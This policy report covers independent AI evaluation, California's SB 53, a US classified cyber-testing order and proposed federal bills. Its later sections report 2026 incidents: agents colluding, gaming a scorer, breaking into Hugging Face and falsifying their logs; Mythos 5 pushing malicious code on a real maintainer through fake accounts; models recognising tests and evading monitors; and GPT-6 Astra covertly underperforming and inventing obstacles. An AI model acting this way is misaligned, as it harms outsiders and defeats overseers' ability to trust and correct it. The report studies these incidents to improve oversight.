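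A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, controls its access and plans a larger assessment with it in early 2027. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for funding that would continue even after unflattering findings, but developers could still decline to invite an evaluator back. A regulator could go further by charging developers a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list, so that developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly.

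Publication needs its own rule. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that developers have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before publication. If three of ten assessments went badly and the developers withdrew from all three, the public would see only the seven reassuring reports. A contract with an exit clause should at least require the evaluator to announce if the developer uses it.

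### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation can break its terms of use, for example by trying to jailbreak a chatbot, and the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to take such action against people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published an account of the workshop where Chowdhury spoke. Another speaker, Elazari, described how safe harbours had spread in computer security and said that AI red-teaming had become more urgent but outside testers did not have enough protection.

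Under the EU Code's rules on monitoring models after release, companies promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. Evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers evaluators whom the company has accepted, so it may not protect a researcher with an ordinary account.

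Embedded evaluators face other legal problems because they learn so much. A court can order them to hand over their records. A US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to tell the developer about such demands, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also warn that if assessments remain voluntary, the companies that take part will carry legal risks that their rivals avoid, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

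### Too few qualified testers

Demand for evaluators is growing. Illinois has passed a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Relatively few organisations can do embedded assessments, and they may have to take staff away from pre-release testing.

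A rough calculation suggests how many people the work needs. Suppose ten companies each release three models a year that require full assessment. If five evaluators spend 20 business days on each of the Code's four fixed risks, the total is

10 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 12,000 working days

or about 55 people working full time. If the same ten companies each hosted three permanent embedded teams of six, the size of Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, they would need 180 people. These are small numbers for the industry. The difficulty is finding people who know both the risk and the models, can pass security checks, and have no recent ties to a developer, when the developers themselves are the main employers of such people.

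Standard contracts and shared methods would save evaluators some time, and several organisations could combine their expertise on one assessment. Cooling-off periods worsen the shortage of evaluators because they discourage people from taking the job. Higher pay would help, but the money could not come from the companies under evaluation. Moving quickly also carries risks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US civil liberties group CDT, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

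The AI Office could use its scoring system to limit abuse of the Code's exception for companies that find no evaluator. It could publish a list of organisations that meet its criteria and have free capacity. A company claiming the exception would then have to explain why none of them was suitable, or why they had all turned down its terms.

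## California's disclosure law and the classified US tests

Neither California nor the federal government publishes a list of tests that a frontier model must pass. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets each large developer choose its own tests, but requires it to publish its plans and a summary of its results, and penalises it if it fails to follow those plans. The federal government, by contrast, has its own classified tests of how well models can hack, and taking part is officially voluntary.

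### Who SB 53 covers

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. Under the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total. For example, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ calculations in its original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

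Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but must also report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under that clause for ignoring these duties.

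The law concerns "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or commits a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
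- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If a criminal group directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, it would be providing human oversight, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition. The EU's Code does cover such attacks.

### What large developers disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to test for risks, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name any test. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

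Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A developer can publish the report on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

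The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. The company sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materialises. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face break-in, over which California sued OpenAI in November 2026, shows how narrow the definition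 is. Unless the break-in counted as a catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its models had also deceived the company in this way.

### Checking a claim about testing

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological and cyber risks for at least 20 working days. Its report on the next model states that "independent experts assessed the model before release", but those experts were two contractors who had five days with a version that still refused dangerous requests.

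A reader who compared the report with the framework would notice that the report gives no number of days, but could not find out the real figure. The contractors could reveal it if their contract allowed them to speak and someone knew whom to ask. SB 53 doesn't guarantee that they can speak, and it doesn't require the report to name them.

An employee who works on these risks could tell the state's attorney general. The law prohibits retaliation against such employees if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't mention outside evaluators.

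The attorney general could then sue. The broken promise would be easier to prove, because five days is less than 20. The sentence about independent experts is literally true, so the state would have to show that it was materially misleading. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

There might also be little evidence. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, to keep the unredacted information for five years. But it doesn't require the company to keep the test logs that would show how many days the contractors had and which version they tested.

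The outcome depends heavily on how the company worded its framework. If the company had promised only "external testing where appropriate", the same five-day test would not have broken that promise. SB 53 therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, while SaferAI rates precise ones higher.

California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A finding that a company had lied about safety could also drive customers away, so the fine probably understates the deterrent.

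California considered a stronger check, annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a July 2025 analysis of the bill by a California Assembly committee. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't include them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The example above supports this, since the attorney general would probably learn about the five days only if an insider came forward.

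A small amendment to SB 53 would help by requiring disclosures about the "extent" of outside testing to include the evaluators' names, the model version, the number of working days and the level of access. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that even OpenAI has asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards".

### "Trust but verify"

The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments that act too early may lock in bad policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and relies on the government to check their claims.

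The report, which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, 2026, recommends that California do three things:

- strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models
- ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces its successors

Singer and colleagues also want the state to think carefully about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports, because early choices will shape the system for years.

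The recommendations match the law's main gaps, but the report overstates how much the law lets the state "verify." SB 53 gives no agency an express power to test a model or inspect test records on request. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports that companies write, and the attorney general can go to court. Until the state has its own evaluators or can require companies to hire evaluators, it will trust companies' accounts far more than it verifies them.

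Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome, as the report discloses. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the bill also had an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The resulting law, like California's, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

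Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires leading developers to have independent third parties check every year whether the developers follow their own frameworks. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this approach to US securities law, which lets a company sell a risky investment if it is honest about the risks. SB 315 does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

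In the earlier example, an Illinois auditor could ask for the contractors' invoices and access records, and would soon find that they had worked for five days instead of 20. An auditor checking the vaguer promise of testing "where appropriate" would have little to object to. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* finds that such reviews can make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and outsiders more confident that they do. But a compliance review can't show that the framework is good enough.

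| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests fixed by law | None | None | None |
| Independent annual audit | Dropped before enactment | Dropped before enactment | Required |

A company that uses one framework in all three states would have its promises audited because Illinois requires it. That audit could also expose a violation of SB 53, if California's attorney general has access to the results.

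Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This speed is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but not against audits, which work whatever tests a company uses.

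### The 2023 order and NIST's testing centre

The federal government imposed a reporting duty before California did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required companies developing very large models to give the government their red-teaming results, including those on help with biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws. It did not set a standard that the models had to meet. The initial threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure California later chose.

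President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety, such as whether models act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

NIST kept its testing centre after the change of president. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and still had that name in December 2026. It tests models and develops guidance on testing, mostly through voluntary cooperation with developers. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public.

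### How a model becomes "covered"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains its text, which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for using it. The process has four main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
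2. Agencies assess the model's hacking abilities with the classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether the model qualifies. The director consults other officials, including the head of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together.

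The trusted partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the general public could wait longer than 30 days. NIST's director has only a consulting role in setting up the process, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The access period of up to 30 days was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The EU Code instead sets a minimum period, which is 20 business days for most evaluations.

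The federal scheme differs from SB 53 in almost every respect.

| | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests | The developer | Federal agencies |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Who judges the results | The developer | The director of the NSA |
| What the public sees | The framework and a summary of results | No tests or thresholds |
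| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for large developers | Officially no |

The federal tests would cover some of what California leaves out, including a model's usefulness to criminals who stay in control of an attack. But a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens and only average at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the agencies had met their August 1 deadline and said talks on the next steps had begun. The White House did not release the framework, although *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

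It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which needs early access to models for its own tests.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A realistic hacking test may reveal flaws in software that people still use, so publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on the published questions, which is why MLCommons hides its official prompts. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid a delay could aim for a score just below it. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company may learn its own result even though the public does not.

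None of these reasons applies to the framework itself. A company could not cheat on a test by reading how to apply for it, how long the government has to answer, or how to challenge a decision. Competitors of the three companies that saw the draft have an obvious interest in those rules.

The government could also publish the benchmark's size and margin of error without revealing any questions. Suppose the benchmark had 40 tasks and a model needed to complete 20 of them to be covered. If the tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate of 45% would reach 20 about three times in ten, and one with a true rate of 55% would fall short about one time in five. Outsiders can't currently tell how often such errors occur or whether anyone has tried to measure them, though the errors might matter little if officials also used their judgement.

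### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. Several agencies contribute to the benchmark, but nobody outside the process is responsible for catching mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital network or small bank that is turned down cannot know why.

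The NSA has interests in these models beyond testing them. It exploits software flaws in its intelligence work, and in a June 5 memorandum the president told national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff. The NSA may therefore be testing models that it is also keen to use. That is a good reason to have somebody else check its tests, though it doesn't mean they are biased.

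The federation proposes two fixes. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. Government officials would still make the final decisions.

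These research centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres that the federation names and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. Having a second, separately funded body such as CAISI retest a random sample of models would reduce that problem. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. With only 30 days available, the assessor would probably have to work alongside the NSA instead of after it.

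### How voluntary the scheme is

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

Events in June suggested refusing might be difficult. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really creating compulsory preapproval, because the administration had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term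 default. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations.

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes these cases as part of a pattern of company-by-company intervention without clear rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". There is strong evidence that the government can restrict releases, but all these cases came before the framework was finished, so they don't show how the framework works in practice. An informal system may be worse for developers than a licensing law, which would normally set deadlines, require reasons and allow appeals.

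*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, offers a more hopeful reading. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark, and that such a benchmark is a firmer foundation than the 2023 order provided. The benchmark would first need to cover more than hacking. Companies would also need a way to contest a result in court, perhaps before judges and lawyers with security clearances.

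### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Pressure for binding federal rules grew in autumn 2026. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to require government-set standards and independent evaluations, and not to override stronger state laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Later that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

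The most specific proposal for common hazard levels is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

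The common scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would replace the differing thresholds that companies now write for themselves. Inspectors can classify a nuclear facility largely by measuring the kind and amount of material it holds, but an AI model's hazard depends on how well testers elicit its abilities, and it can change when someone connects the model to new tools. The scale would therefore need rules on elicitation and retesting as well as a list of levels.

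The document also proposes federal examiners who would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and test whether the safeguards matched each model's hazard level. Unlike the evaluators in OpenAI's current pilots, they would not need the company's invitation. Their job would be limited to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions.

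Three bills put similar ideas into legal text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| Bill | Sponsor | Who tests | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
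| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act is closest to the idea of resident examiners. It would require tests before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect stop the company from fully automating its AI research.

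The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one is a Republican. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, when GPT-6 Astra would be nearly two years old.

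The White House is moving faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. That leaves companies less than a month to find qualified, independent auditors.

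## Whether fixed tests keep pace with capability

An auditor's confirmation that a company ran every test on its list has little value if the list is out of date. In July 2026, two cybersecurity tests of frontier models became security incidents, one at OpenAI and one at the UK's AISI. In both, AI agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, although nobody had told them to.

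### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

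The trouble usually started when agents were mistakenly given a flaw that nobody could exploit, which made their task impossible. They looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, and that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their task.

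The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The rate is low, but investigators and inspectors depend on those records.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its investigation left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of July 19, when five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

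METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that an investigation could take weeks or months.

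### The attack on a software project

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, which seven models tried to hack in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

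AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That only partly explains the behavior, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

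AISI later replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 clarifications to the notes that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. One was that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

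The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it sometimes cited the system's 2026 dates as evidence, although the year was 2026. The bad reasons always favoured continuing the attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training to test this.

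Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's behaviour concerning and acknowledges that it affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from the company's own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, which told Claude it had no internet access when, by mistake, it did.

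### What the lists had missed

Existing checklists covered some of what happened. The EU's Code of Practice covers loss of control, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for deception and for collusion between AI systems. But these items are written as if a test were a safe place to observe a model. The Code's sandbox requirement comes closest to addressing the problem, but AISI had a sandbox and no agent tried to break out of it. The agents reached real people through the internet connection that AISI had given them.

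Judging by the two incidents, a reviewer should ask four questions before a test starts:

- Can the model solve every task without breaking the rules?
- Can agents in separate runs contact one another or find what earlier agents left behind?
- Whom could an agent reach outside the test, and who would notice while it was happening?
- Could an agent alter the record of what it did?

Whether test runs are separate affects the statistics as well as safety. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

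AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1, it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

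### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards").

The evidence is mixed on whether anyone could have foreseen the July attack. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a surprise, and AISI said it was also surprised by how severe its own incident was. But OpenAI had already had incidents during training. If those resembled the July attack, the company will find it harder to argue that it had no warning.

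A ruling for California could give developers a reason to check whether their tests are properly contained, even where no checklist requires it. It would also weaken the argument that running the customary tests is enough.

### How a fixed test loses value

A test can also become misleading without causing any incident. This can happen in four ways, and how each distorts the results depends on what the test measures.

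| What happens | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of safeguards or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach the top score | Differences between strong models disappear | Differences between good safeguards disappear |
| Questions leak into training | The model may look more capable than it is | The model may look safer than it is |
| The model recognises the test | The model may look less capable, if it holds back | The model may look safer, or less safe if it assumes that nothing is real |
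| The model secretly underperforms | The model looks less capable than it is | Results may be unreliable if the model helps to build or mark the test |

Overestimating a dangerous ability may delay a useful product, but it rarely puts anyone at risk. Errors are more serious when they make a dangerous model look weak or a badly protected one look safe.

### Top scores

OpenAI had to replace its ExploitBench benchmark after Astra scored 100%. AISI has faced the same problem. Basckeira reports in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* that no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges as of April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack.

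Two models can both get a perfect score on a test even if one fails ten times as often as the other. On a test with 100 independent tasks, a model that fails 1 task in 100 has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and a model that fails 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance. If the tasks are harmful requests that the model should refuse, the first model would comply with about 10,000 in a million and the second with about 1,000.

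### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software problems by running each project's own tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Tasks that reject correct solutions lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so a believable score can be wrong for both reasons at once. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution that a model is likely to write. Without memorised answers, a model could score at most about 90%, so a score of 96% would suggest that it had memorised some of the accepted answers. An evaluator who had not audited the tasks would probably take the 96% as evidence of high capability.

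Leaked SWE-bench Verified problems make models look better at coding than they are. Leaks are worse for safeguard tests, because a developer may report excellent results for a model that has learned to refuse 1,000 published jailbreaks but is still vulnerable to new ones.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

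Järviniemi and colleagues show how much this can complicate a result. They ran eight models several times on each of 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the models' reasoning to see why attacks stopped short.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
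|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds.

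Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that someone might be testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misconduct is probably no higher than about 1%. But if it recognised 270 of those runs as tests and would have behaved well in them however it ordinarily behaves, only the other 30 provide evidence about its ordinary conduct, and its true rate could be as high as about 10%. Testers can't be sure which runs the model recognised, because its output may not show that it suspected a test. When testers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise,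 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment.

A different kind of suspicion, that the environment is fake, can make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, and might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 said much the same about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, which seems right after what happened in July.

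### Hidden underperformance

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented comparable tasks as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

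The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI argues that an open refusal would often have been reasonable. But Astra didn't refuse openly, which makes evaluation harder. Staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

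These results show that a frontier model can underperform selectively without routine monitoring catching it. They do not prove that Astra hides its skills in safety evaluations, because the tasks were research tasks, not tests of dangerous abilities. Selective underperformance also matters for evaluations that models help to run, such as AISI's study, in which Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results.

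One remedy is to describe matching tasks in different ways and compare the scores, as OpenAI did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 16% to 10%, evaluators would need about 490 independent items under each description. With 20 items under each, as in OpenAI's set of browser flaws, they would almost certainly find nothing conclusive.

### Risks before release

Most of the schemes described so far focus on models nearing public release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage those risks.

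The Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing, supports this. A developer may also train a model further after testing it, and use it inside the company for months to write code and run experiments.

AISI's argument is strongest for risks from a model's own conduct. A test just before release is still useful against misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal seeking help with a weapon, because outsiders normally have no access until then. The exceptions are theft of the model and misuse by employees, which can both happen before release.

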